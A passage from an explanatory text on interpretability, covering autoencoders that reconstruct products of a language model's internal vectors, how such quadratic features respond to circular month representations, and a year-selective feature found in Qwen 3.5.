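where $x$ is the language model's internal vector and $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of products $xx^\top$ instead of $x$ itself.

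For a circle with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and a diagonal matrix with entries $p$ and $q$, the strength is

$$p\cos^2\theta + q\sin^2\theta = \frac{p+q}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}\cos 2\theta.$$

If $p = q$, the feature responds equally to every point on the circle, so it can detect that a word is a month, whichever month it is. If $p \ne q$, the response varies, but only with the second harmonic, so January and July, half a circle apart, would always get the same response. One can recover the position by projecting $x$ onto the eigenvectors of $W_i$, which span the plane of the circle.

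Dooms and colleagues report that multidimensional features are very common in language models, and that combining several directions in one feature lowers the reconstruction error. Autoencoders with different constraints learned different features but found the same subspace of the model's internal vectors. This resembles repeated blocks of a group representation, where the data determine the space but not the individual coordinates.

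One example from the language model Qwen 3.5 is a feature that responds selectively to years. Plotting the model's internal vectors along the feature's main directions shows how the years are arranged, but doesn't test any operation on them. Testing whether a single matrix maps each year's vector to the next year's would require fitting the matrix to some pairs of consecutive years and checking it on others.
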